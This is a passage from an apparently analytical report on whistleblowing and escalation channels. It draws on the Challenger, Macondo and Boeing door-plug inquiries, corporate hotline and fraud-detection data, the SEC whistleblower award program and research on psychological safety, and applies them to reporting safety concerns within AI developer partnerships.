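The main failure on the rig was therefore that people did not notice the danger. The cement results were a separate failure of communication between companies, because Halliburton passed on a test result without saying that it was bad. Automatic alarms, which don't depend on anyone's courage to speak up, were also unreliable. *US Coast Guard slams Transocean* (2011) reports that the Coast Guard's investigators blamed the crew's failure to shut down the well after the blowout on bypassed alarms and automatic shutdown systems, along with poor maintenance and training.

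### The door plug: a removal nobody recorded

On 5 January 2024 a door plug blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 at about 14,800 feet over Oregon, and eight people suffered minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where an exit door could go. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that all four bolts that should have held the plug down were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft to Alaska Airlines (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug*, 2025).

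Spirit AeroSystems had built the fuselage and sent it to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug bolted on. On 1 September 2023 Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit's workers at the factory were responsible for the repair, but only Boeing's workers could open the plug to give them access. The repair took more than two weeks. A Spirit mechanic recorded the rivets as replaced, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. Boeing's staff twice escalated the problem to more senior managers through an internal tracking tool, which Spirit's workers could not see.

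Escalation worked for the rivets. An entry on 17 September even noted that if the plug had to come off, someone must first write a removal record. Boeing uses this record to list the steps for restoring a part and to make sure an inspector checks the result. On 18 September, someone opened the plug without writing one. The only door-team member with experience of the task was on leave. On the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed the plug without its bolts.

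Boeing employees exchanged a photograph of the closed plug that evening while discussing how to restore the cabin interior. The three bolt positions visible in the photograph are empty. An inspector signed off the related work the next day by checking the paperwork, which did not mention the plug. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

As far as investigators could establish, nobody raised the alarm because nobody had noticed. But Boeing had plenty of warning that its removal process was unreliable, and its attempts to fix it did not work. It revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, until they ran to more than 50 pages and gave more space to exceptions than to the cases where a record was needed. The process featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. Employees filed 35 reports about it through Speak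 Up, Boeing's internal reporting programme, between January 2019 and April 2024, some of them after the accident. Boeing responded with further revisions, training and reminders. It began a formal risk assessment in June 2023 but had not finished it when the aircraft left the factory.

It is unknown whether fear played any part. Most of the production workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but a few feared reprisal or doubted that a report would achieve anything. The NTSB planned a wider survey for October 2024, postponed it because of a strike, and then dropped it because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions at the factory in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, an expert panel reported that Boeing staff questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them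 from retaliation, but the panel studied a certification unit, not the production line.

### Would a better channel have prevented these accidents?

Challenger is the strongest candidate for an accident that an escalation rule might have prevented. Had NASA required Marshall to pass on any contractor's objection to a launch, even a withdrawn one, Aldrich and Moore would have heard it. The Commission thought they would then probably have postponed the launch, and the launch director testified that he would have waited for 53°F. Such claims may be sincere, but they were made after the disaster, and Aldrich went ahead that morning despite hearing Rockwell's misgivings about the ice.

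Before the Challenger launch, NASA had asked all parties to contact Aldrich or Moore directly with any objection based on the weather, but nobody at Thiokol did. Boisjoly testified that he had given his opinion and accepted that the decision belonged to management. If a rule had automatically sent disagreements to more senior managers, he would not have had to go over the heads of both his employer and its customer.

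At Macondo, a more modest change might have helped, such as requiring Halliburton to state plainly whether each test had passed and BP to reply before anyone pumped cement. A confidential hotline for the crew would have done little about a test they had misread. Boeing already had 35 reports, and more would probably have made little difference. The most promising remedy there is mechanical and doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting a problem. Boeing and Spirit have designed retention devices that stop workers from installing the cabin wall over a plug unless the plug is secured.

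All of these judgments benefit from hindsight. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch criteria, and that his level settled many problems without taking them to Aldrich. Judging whether his superiors should have heard about every such problem would require knowing how many similar objections managers had overruled before flights that went well, and disaster inquiries do not collect that figure. Boeing's case is unusual in providing some comparable evidence. After the blowout, airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 aircraft covered by an emergency order and found the plug bolts in place on every one they inspected. Boeing's faulty process had usually produced a safe aircraft, which may be partly why its managers tolerated it for so long.

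A developer or distributor can withdraw an AI model after release, so a late warning keeps some of its value, whereas nobody could call back Challenger after launch. However, an AI safety researcher will often be in Boisjoly's position, able to say that a model is going beyond the conditions anyone has tested but not how likely it is to cause harm. If the partners launch unless somebody proves the model is dangerous, that researcher will usually lose the argument, even if the channel works well. The OpenAI executives, for example, had read their employees' emails about monitoring and still put the release date ahead of those concerns.

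## Company hotline records and fraud-detection data

Unlike news stories and accident inquiries, hotline records include complaints that companies investigated and closed without anyone outside the company hearing of them, so they give some idea of how often people report problems and how many of those reports prove correct.

### Report volume and later lawsuits

Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University obtained internal hotline records from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline and case-management systems. Their study, published in 2020, covered nearly two million reports from about 1,000 public companies, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*. The complaints ranged from accounting and theft to harassment and workplace safety. NAVEX withheld names and the text of the complaints,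 but the researchers could see what type of person made each report, how much detail it gave and whether management reviewed it.

Stubben and Welch used three measures of how actively each company used its system, including the number of reports from employees, and compared them with the company's later legal troubles. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives estimates from an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. The estimates are for a one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one.

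| Outcome | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

The 2020 article also linked higher report volume to fewer and smaller government fines, according to the anti-corruption centre U4.

These results are not surprising, because a low number of reports can mean that employees are keeping quiet about misconduct. Managers who learn of a problem early through a report can also deal with it before anyone sues. In an article that NAVEX (2018) reposted, Stubben and Welch wrote that many executive teams had a goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling employees that the hotline exists. Companies whose accounts showed more signs of earnings manipulation tended to use their reporting systems less, as did companies with weaker governance.

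The correlation between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits does not show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable, and good management could produce both a trusted hotline and fewer lawsuits. An opposite bias is also likely, because companies with worse problems should attract more reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotline use look harmful. More reports still went with fewer lawsuits, which is some evidence that reporting helps, but nobody knows how large either bias is. An experiment that introduced or promoted hotlines at randomly chosen companies would give a much clearer answer.

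In their 2018 results, Stubben and Welch found no association in either direction between use of internal systems and reports to regulators. This does not support another argument hotline vendors make, as Welch does in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, that employees without a good internal system will take their complaints outside.

A count of reports also doesn't show how the company responded. In a case described by Audit Analytics, MiMedx employees reported in November 2016 that the company was recording revenue illegally. MiMedx denied it and sued two of them. An internal investigation later confirmed misconduct, and the company had to restate its accounts.

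### What hotlines receive

NAVEX sells reporting systems and publishes yearly benchmarks from its customers' records. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025, 82% of them from North America. NAVEX profits when companies regard reporting as normal and valuable, and its data come only from organisations that chose to buy a system. The benchmark also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year, so the weakest channels are missing.

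The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. The middle 80% of organisations fell between 0.3 and 13.6. Organisations that logged reports from every source, including conversations with managers, had a median of 2.36, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only phone and web reports. Two AI partners with equally open cultures could therefore publish very different figures because they count different sources.

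At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, gives 56% for its own cases. Investigators wholly or partly confirmed 44% of the allegations on which they reached a finding. The rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones. One reason for the difference may be that investigators cannot easily question an anonymous reporter. At the median organisation, reporters returned to the system to follow up on only 31% of anonymous reports.

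The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. Depending on the category, organisations closed between 15% and 25% of cases on the day they arrived, but NAVEX warns that some of these were still under investigation in another department. Similarly, if an AI company marked reports closed once it had forwarded them to its partner, its response times would look excellent even if the partner never opened them.

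The category closest to a warning about an AI model is "product quality and safety", which covers claims that a product is unsafe for its intended use or puts others at risk. It accounted for about 16,000 reports, or 0.69% of the total. Investigators confirmed 69% of those on which they reached a finding, compared with 32% for discrimination and 16% for retaliation. They can often inspect a defective product, whereas discrimination and retaliation cases usually depend on someone's motive. The typical organisation took 36 days to close a product-safety case, which is too slow for a concern raised the week before a launch.

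NAVEX's outcome figures give little information about whether anyone removed a hazard. Organisations took no action on 13.7% of confirmed reports, and on 22.4% of those about the environment, health and safety. Most of the other outcomes are policy changes or actions directed at people, such as dismissal, discipline or training, and no category covers repairing a product or delaying its release.

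Third parties, meaning people who do not work for the organisation, filed about 10% of the reports.

| Median organisation, except the last row | Employees | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | 58% | 45% |
| Allegations confirmed | 43% | 33% |
| No action taken on confirmed reports (all organisations combined) | 10.9% | 16.4% |

An organisation that opens its channel to outsiders should therefore expect a somewhat lower share of confirmed reports, but one in three is still a substantial share. NAVEX does not separate suppliers and contractors from customers, who may know much less about how the organisation works. It suspects that customers account for much of the lower rate of anonymous reporting, since they do not depend on the organisation for a job. A data labeller at an agency with one large client might well want more anonymity than an employee would.

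Partners' staff will often know of a problem only secondhand, for example because a colleague at the developer mentioned a skipped test. Welch writes that secondhand reports in the NAVEX data proved more credible than people had assumed, so intake staff should not dismiss a report just because it is secondhand.

### Who uncovers fraud

Hotline records cover only problems that people reported. Fraud researchers start with frauds that came to light and trace how each was discovered, which gives a better idea of how much outsiders contribute to detection.

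The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, with slight overlap between the categories. Overall, 34% of tips came from outside the organisation, and 14% were anonymous.

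Multiplying 43% by 34% suggests that outsiders' tips uncovered about 15% of all the frauds, roughly as many as internal audit did. Tips from vendors, the group most like an AI partner company, uncovered about 5%. These figures are the most direct numerical evidence for opening a company's channel to its partners' staff. A company that accepted tips only from its own employees could miss some of these cases or learn of them later. The evidence supports giving outsiders access in general, but it does not show whether a partner's hotline, an independent intake or a regulator should receive their reports.

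Outsiders may also need a formal channel more than employees do. In the ACFE cases, whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often reported to their direct supervisor (32% of such reports). An outsider, such as a cloud engineer who notices a missing safety review, has no supervisor at the developer to tell.

Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. As with the lawsuit figures, better-run organisations may simply be more likely to have a hotline. Frauds uncovered by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, while those caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted six. ACFE's members chose which cases to submit, and nobody knows how many vendors saw a fraud and did not report it.

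Frauds committed by a company's own management come to light differently. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and were left with 216 after excluding small companies, dismissed cases, settlements below $3 million and some other cases. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out whose actions first led to the alleged fraud's exposure. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

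No single group uncovered more than a fifth of the frauds. In the 2009 manuscript, Dyck and colleagues attribute 17% to employees, 13% each to the media and to regulators outside the financial markets, 10% to auditors and 7% to the SEC. The employee share may be too low, since a journalist's unnamed source could have been an employee. The researchers think employees and industry regulators do well because they come across the relevant information in their normal work, whereas a lawyer or securities regulator has to go looking for it. An engineer who hosts a model or a contractor who labels its outputs also comes across relevant information in the course of their work.

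Employees who exposed fraud often suffered for it. In 45% of these cases, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, the company allegedly fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect.

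These cases had all become public, so they cannot show how often an internal report stopped a fraud early. They are still a useful check on the ACFE figures, which probably overstate how readily an AI developer would act on a partner's warning. A company losing money to a dishonest buyer has good reason to welcome a vendor's tip, but an AI developer warned about its next release may have to delay its own product, which makes its position more like that of the managers in the shareholder cases.

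### Applying these figures to AI safety

Someone can raise a concern about an AI model without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, so a hotline could easily misclassify it. In the NAVEX database, 8% of reports were inquiries, which NAVEX leaves out of its substantiation rate. If the cloud engineer asks whether a safety review took place, intake staff could log the message as an inquiry, answer it and never investigate. It would be safer for staff to check whether the answer could affect a release and, if so, treat the message as a safety concern.

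Warnings about what a model might do are also hard to confirm. Many would probably be closed for "insufficient information", and NAVEX excludes such cases from its substantiation rate. A partnership could therefore report a high rate that leaves out its most important disagreements. Recording the factual claim separately from the judgment about risk would at least keep both visible, and someone with authority over the release could then make the decision about risk.

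Finally, few people may know enough about a particular model to report a problem with it. If 500 people across two partner companies worked on one, at NAVEX's median rate they would file about eight reports a year on all subjects, too few to enter its database. If 0.69% of those concerned product safety, the partners would receive one such report about every 18 years. People who build and test a model would surely raise safety concerns more often than the average retail or hospital worker, but even 20 times as often would mean only about one report a year, which is not enough to show statistically whether the channel was working.

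Small numbers also weaken anonymity. If six people attended the meeting at which someone agreed to skip a test, a report that mentions the meeting narrows the possible reporters to six, and the one who objected aloud is the obvious suspect. The reporter can leave out identifying details, but investigators may then have too little information to investigate.

A small partnership would learn more from tracking each concern through to the decision than from counting reports. It could also send test reports through the channel, such as a fictitious message from a contractor about a missing review, and measure how long each takes to reach someone who could stop the release.

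## The SEC whistleblower program

Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's investment markets, has given people who expose violations of securities law a share of the money collected as a result. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Companies don't usually pay people who report to their hotlines, so the SEC's yearly figures give some idea of what payment adds to a regulator's reporting channel.

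### How the awards work

To qualify for an award, someone must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions above $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the sanctions collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One person won an award in fiscal 2025 (the year to 30 September) for helping staff understand complicated transactions and find witnesses, but received no payment because nothing had been collected by then.

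Outsiders to a company, such as investors, competitors and market observers, can also qualify for awards. They made up about 38% of the people who received awards in fiscal 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). An engineer at a cloud company who has evidence that a partner misled its investors could therefore claim an award on the same terms as the partner's own staff.

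Whistleblowers don't have to report internally first, but the rules give them reasons to do so. An internal report can raise the award percentage and excuse a delay in going to the SEC that might otherwise reduce the award. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as received on the day of the internal report, so they keep their place ahead of a colleague who went straight to the SEC in the meantime. When a company investigates and reports itself to the SEC, the person who prompted the investigation can get credit for the information the company provides. In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal reporting had led their employer to do this.

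The higher percentage for reporting internally matters mainly in large cases, or when several people divide one award. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a person should get the full 30% if that would come to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. If the SEC collects $10 million, the presumed award is $3 million whether or not the person told their employer first. If it collects $40 million, the award can be anywhere from $4 million to $12 million, and raising the share from 20% to 25% for an internal report would add $2 million. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the increase has been worth in practice, because the SEC usually removes the percentage from its published orders to protect the person's identity.

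The SEC can reduce a whistleblower's award for some kinds of conduct. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards because people had waited unreasonably long to report, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It cut none for interfering with a company's internal reporting system. This gives companies little reassurance, because the penalty applies to people who use an internal system and undermine it, not to people who go straight to the SEC.

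### Tips and awards in 2025 and 2026

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. Most of the 48 had probably sent their tips in earlier years, because a tip can earn an award only after the SEC has investigated, won a case and reviewed the claim. Dividing 48 by 27,000, which gives 0.18%, therefore does not produce a success rate. Many useful tips also never qualify for an award, for example because the sanctions came to less than $1 million.

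Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips. Excluding their tips raises the figure to 0.32%, even though the SEC's treatment of everyone else doesn't change.

Decisions on award claims are a better comparison. The SEC denied awards to 275 individuals that year, so about 15% of those who got a final decision received one. Even this is not the chance that a typical tip will earn an award, because only people who think their information contributed to a case apply, and a few apply for almost everything. The SEC (2022) described two claimants who had each submitted hundreds of frivolous applications before it barred them. Staff have to process those claims too, which delays the good ones.

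The SEC published its fiscal 2026 whistleblower report on 16 November 2026. The SEC made 65 individual awards worth more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Individual awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
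| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards can make up much of a year's total. In fiscal 2024, two people shared $98 million of the $255 million awarded. The lower totals since then do not by themselves show that the typical recipient is receiving less.

The program's fiscal 2026 results looked worse during the year than at its end. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded about $88 million, nearly 90% of it to three people. At least 14 others had received less than $500,000 each. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, concluded that the average award had never been smaller. Most of the awards were small, but the article compares a median for 2026 with means for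 earlier years. Dividing its total by its 27 recipients gives a mean of about $3.3 million, well above the 2025 figure. More than half of the year's awards came after Wang's count.

*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one reason awards have fallen since 2023. A shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, because the fund that pays awards still held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. Falling enforcement may limit future awards. SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money they yielded fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Even if every dollar came from a whistleblower's case, awards at the maximum rate of 30% would total about $330 million, and the real figure will be lower.

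Whistleblower advocates warn that smaller awards will mean fewer tips, but there is no sign of this yet. Carlton Fields, another law firm, noted that the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, excluding those from the two mass filers. The equivalent figure for 2025 was about 15,000. But most people who sent tips in 2025 could not have known how low that year's awards would be, so any effect would probably appear later.

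### Recipients who had first reported internally

In fiscal 2021, about 60% of award recipients were current or former insiders of the company they reported. The SEC found that more than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally before going to the SEC, or had understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew. Companies and lawyers often shorten this to "75% reported internally first", which omits that the figure includes insiders who told nobody because they believed management already knew, and that it excludes outsiders. The insiders who met either condition made up about 45% of all recipients.

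Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022) points out that a larger share of successful insiders had skipped internal reporting than in earlier years, and treats this as a sign of trouble inside companies. The SEC has stopped publishing the figure, as an article on JD Supra notes, and its fiscal 2025 report omits it, so it is hard to check whether the change continued.

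The figure would be difficult to interpret even if the SEC still published it, because it describes only people who won awards. Imagine 1,000 insiders who each see a violation:

| | Reported internally first | Went straight to the SEC | Share internal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a violation and reported it | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Sent a tip to the SEC | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Won an award | 6 | 2 | 75% |

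In this invented example, companies deal with most of the internal reports, so only 100 of the 800 people go on to the SEC. Those 100 are more likely to win awards than the people who went straight there, perhaps because they have spent longer collecting documents or can prove that management knew. This produces the same 75% that the SEC published, even though two thirds of the insiders who sent tips had never reported internally. Other assumptions could produce the same 75% with far more or far less internal reporting.

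A fall in the share from one year to the next is just as hard to interpret. Employees may trust their hotlines less, or a different set of old cases may have reached the award stage that year. The 2021 figure shows only that a substantial number of people who eventually collected money from the SEC had first given their employer a chance to act, or thought it had already had one.

### Do rewards weaken internal channels?

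An employee who might earn millions by reporting to the SEC may bypass the company's compliance office. But a company that knows its employees can do this has a strong reason to answer their concerns quickly.

The best field evidence on rewards comes from the False Claims Act, which lets people who expose fraud against the US government claim part of the money it recovers. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that people filed more whistleblower lawsuits under the act where the financial incentives were greater. The government also spent longer investigating these lawsuits, and a larger share ended with the government joining the case or with a settlement. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted opportunists with weak claims, that share should have fallen.

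This fits the finding by Dyck, Morse and Zingales that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, than elsewhere. But both results concern cases that reached the authorities or the public. An extra lawsuit could come from someone who would otherwise have kept quiet, someone whose employer had ignored an internal report, or someone who would have used the hotline if there had been no reward. Only the last is a loss to the internal channel, and a count of lawsuits does not distinguish between the three. Stubben and Welch found that hotline use and reports to regulators were unrelated, which is some evidence against a large shift from one to the other, although their study did not test rewards.

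Lawyers have made more definite predictions. The US Department of Justice began its own award program in 2024. It pays only for misconduct that the government does not already know about, and Debevoise expects this to make employees more likely to go to the department without telling their company. The same program gives companies a reason to move fast. A company that reports itself within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint can still benefit from a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, even if the employee reached the department first. (This 120-day limit applies to the company, unlike the SEC's, which protects the reporter's place.)

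Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) similarly warned that changes to the SEC's rules could encourage people to report to the SEC first. The changes followed the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty*, which limited one federal protection against retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who goes to the SEC first for this reason is afraid of losing a job, and removing the reward would not bring that person back to the hotline.

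Both firms advise companies, and their prediction about incentives does not measure what employees do. Still, their advice shows how rewards could help internal channels. Debevoise tells clients to respond promptly to whistleblowers, take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously and explain the reasons for decisions, partly so that frustrated employees do not take their complaints elsewhere. Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who went public after hearing nothing from OpenAI for two weeks, might have benefited from a company that followed this advice.

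A more direct test would compare the number and quality of hotline reports before and after a reward became available, both at companies the reward covered and at similar companies it did not. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to believe that rewards bring in more serious cases, but to be unsure how they affect hotlines.

### Rule 21F-17 and OpenAI's agreements

A reward does little for someone whose contract seems to forbid them from claiming it. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from obstructing a person who wants to tell the agency about a suspected breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

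A company can break the rule through its paperwork alone. The SEC charged Guggenheim Securities because its compliance manual and training materials told employees not to contact any regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. The SEC has also acted against companies that made employees waive their right to an award.

The rule is particularly relevant to partner companies because it applies beyond employers and employees. In fiscal 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million, a record for this type of case, over settlement agreements that the SEC said had impeded hundreds of the firm's clients and customers from reporting possible violations. An AI developer's nondisclosure agreement with an evaluator or a labelling contractor could raise the same problem if it stopped an individual from talking to the SEC.

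The SEC's enforcement of the rule has varied. It had brought 14 cases by the time of its fiscal 2021 report, and it brought 11 in fiscal 2024 alone, raising the total number of cases for obstructing reports to 32. Over the same period it brought only five cases for retaliation, so it has been much more willing to challenge a contract than to act on behalf of someone who was punished. Debevoise wrote in March 2026 that the SEC had since given the rule less emphasis.

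In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to the complaint, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. If that is accurate, the first term closely resembles the one in Guggenheim's manual, and the SEC has penalised other companies for terms like the second. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect OpenAI's agreements, make the company tell current and former staff about their rights, and fine it.

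OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This does not fully answer the complaint. A policy that permits reporting is little help to an employee who has also signed a contract that appears to prohibit it, because the employee has to guess which document the company will rely on. Removing a ban on criticising the company also leaves in place any requirement to get its consent before reporting. The complaint remains an allegation, and judging it would require the wording of the agreements, including any exceptions. OpenAI's current policy does not require staff to get consent before reporting.

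### Which AI safety concerns could earn an award

Because the SEC's job is to protect investors, it can reward a report about AI safety only when the facts also show a violation of securities law, most likely a misleading statement. Suppose a developer tells investors that every model passes a joint safety review before release, and a cloud engineer has evidence that one did not. If the false claim would have mattered to investors, the SEC might have a case. This can apply to private companies too, because securities fraud laws also cover sales of private shares.

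If the developer had never promised a review, or had told investors that it might skip one, the SEC probably could not act on the engineer's report, even though the hazard would be the same. Similarly, the emails in which OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring of AI agents would matter to the SEC only if the company had told investors something inconsistent with them.

The size of an award therefore depends on the sanctions for misleading investors, and may have little to do with how serious the danger is. Someone who exposes a false claim about a minor safeguard could receive millions, while someone who reports a grave risk that the company has honestly disclosed would get nothing. Companies could also reduce their risk of sanctions by promising less. The best result of the engineer's report would be for the developer to carry out the missing review before anyone is misled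 or harmed, but then there would be no sanctions and so no award.

The program is also slow compared with model releases. In fiscal 2021, the SEC cut awards to whistleblowers who had waited from about two years to more than five before reporting, and enforcement takes more time after a tip arrives. The SEC can penalise a company for what it told investors, but it does not review models or decide whether they are safe to deploy. It also has limited experience with AI cases. It set up a unit for emerging technologies in February 2025, but by March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chair, according to Debevoise.

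Some of the program's rules would be useful in an AI partnership even without rewards, most clearly the one that protects a reporter's place. If the engineer first reports to the cloud company, and the cloud company takes three weeks to pass the report to the developer, the developer could count its deadline for a decision from the date of the engineer's report. Each company would then have a reason to forward reports promptly, and the engineer would not lose time by reporting to the wrong company first. The partners could also copy the SEC's ban on obstructive agreements by stating in every contract, including those with evaluators and labelling agencies, that confidentiality terms do not restrict reports to public authorities.

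Two people sent 44% of the SEC's tips in fiscal 2025, and an independent intake should also plan for reporters like them. A partnership that accepted reports only from its own companies' staff would be unlikely to receive thousands from one person, but one that opened its channel to the public might. The public channel would need a way to group repeated reports without discarding a new and serious one among them.

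## Surveys of speaking up and silence at work

Hotline and award records describe people who reported something. Surveys and interviews can also reach people who saw a problem and said nothing, but they rely on what people say about themselves.

### Psychological safety in teams

In the 1990s the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson compared medication errors across hospital teams and found that the better-led teams reported more of them, most likely because their members were more willing to admit errors. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) quotes a nurse from one team who said staff were "never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a mistake, while a nurse from another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

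Edmondson defined psychological safety as the shared belief that a team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She tested the idea at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, where 427 people in 51 teams rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." They also rated how often their team asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors, which Edmondson called learning behaviour. A separate group of 135 managers who received the teams' work also rated the teams.

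Teams that felt safer did more of this. The correlation was 0.80 when team members supplied both ratings (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning behaviour, so psychological safety accounted for about 64% of the variation between teams on the first measure and 36% on the second. Part of the gap is probably shared-method bias. When one person fills in both halves of a questionnaire, a good mood or a wish to sound consistent can raise both scores. The outside managers could not see everything that happened inside a team, which may make their figure too low. Even 0.60 is a strong relationship, but it doesn't show whether feeling safe leads people to speak up or whether good past experiences of speaking up make them feel safe.

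Psychological safety also varied within the company, with differences between teams accounting for about 39% of the variation in people's answers. A company-wide average could therefore hide a team where nobody dares to speak. The safer teams tended to have better access to resources and information and, less certainly, leaders who coached them. Whether a cloud engineer speaks up about a suspicion that a partner has skipped a safety review may thus depend more on who runs the joint launch meeting than on either company's written policy.

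Edmondson reasoned that people would be likely to reveal errors if they also believed the team could do something useful with the information. She measured this as team efficacy, or confidence in what the team can achieve. After she accounted for psychological safety, team efficacy had almost no relationship with learning behaviour when members rated their own, and a modest one when the outside managers did the rating. Answers to the efficacy questions did not correlate very strongly with one another, so a weak result could reflect poor measurement.

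*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Pooling so many samples greatly reduces the role of chance, but it does not remove shared-method bias from studies in which the same people rated both their team's safety and its behaviour.

Asking a teammate for help is also a much smaller step than objecting to a release. High psychological safety makes people more likely to speak up in ordinary meetings, but a team whose members trust each other could still agree not to raise concerns with the partner company.

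### Reasons for keeping quiet

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken of New York University use the term "organizational silence" for the widespread withholding of concerns from superiors. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* traces it to the beliefs that speaking up would bring repercussions and that it would make no difference. The article cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors, to whom most employees would first take a concern, thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

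Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they considered important. The figure is a share of people rather than problems, so someone who had spoken up 50 times and kept quiet once would count among the 34.

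The interviewees often gave more than one reason. The remedies in the table are inferences from those reasons, and Milliken and colleagues did not test them.

| Reason for silence | People (of 40) | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a reputation as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 | Confidential or anonymous reporting |
| Damaging a working relationship | 11 | An intake outside the working team |
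| Expecting that nothing would change | 10 | A reasoned reply from someone with authority to act |
| Losing a job or promotion, or other punishment | 9 | Enforceable protection from retaliation |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 | A report form that describes the hazard without naming a culprit |

Each row differs from the next by only one person, so the order means little. But social worries came up at least as often as formal punishment, and a law against dismissing whistleblowers would do little to address them. Several interviewees described how a person gets a label, colleagues stop trusting them and leave them out of discussions, and eventually they can't do their job well. An investigator can't easily find and reverse any single decision in that chain. This treatment could be even harder to prove in a partnership, because a partner's staff could do the same damage by answering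 the engineer's questions more slowly.

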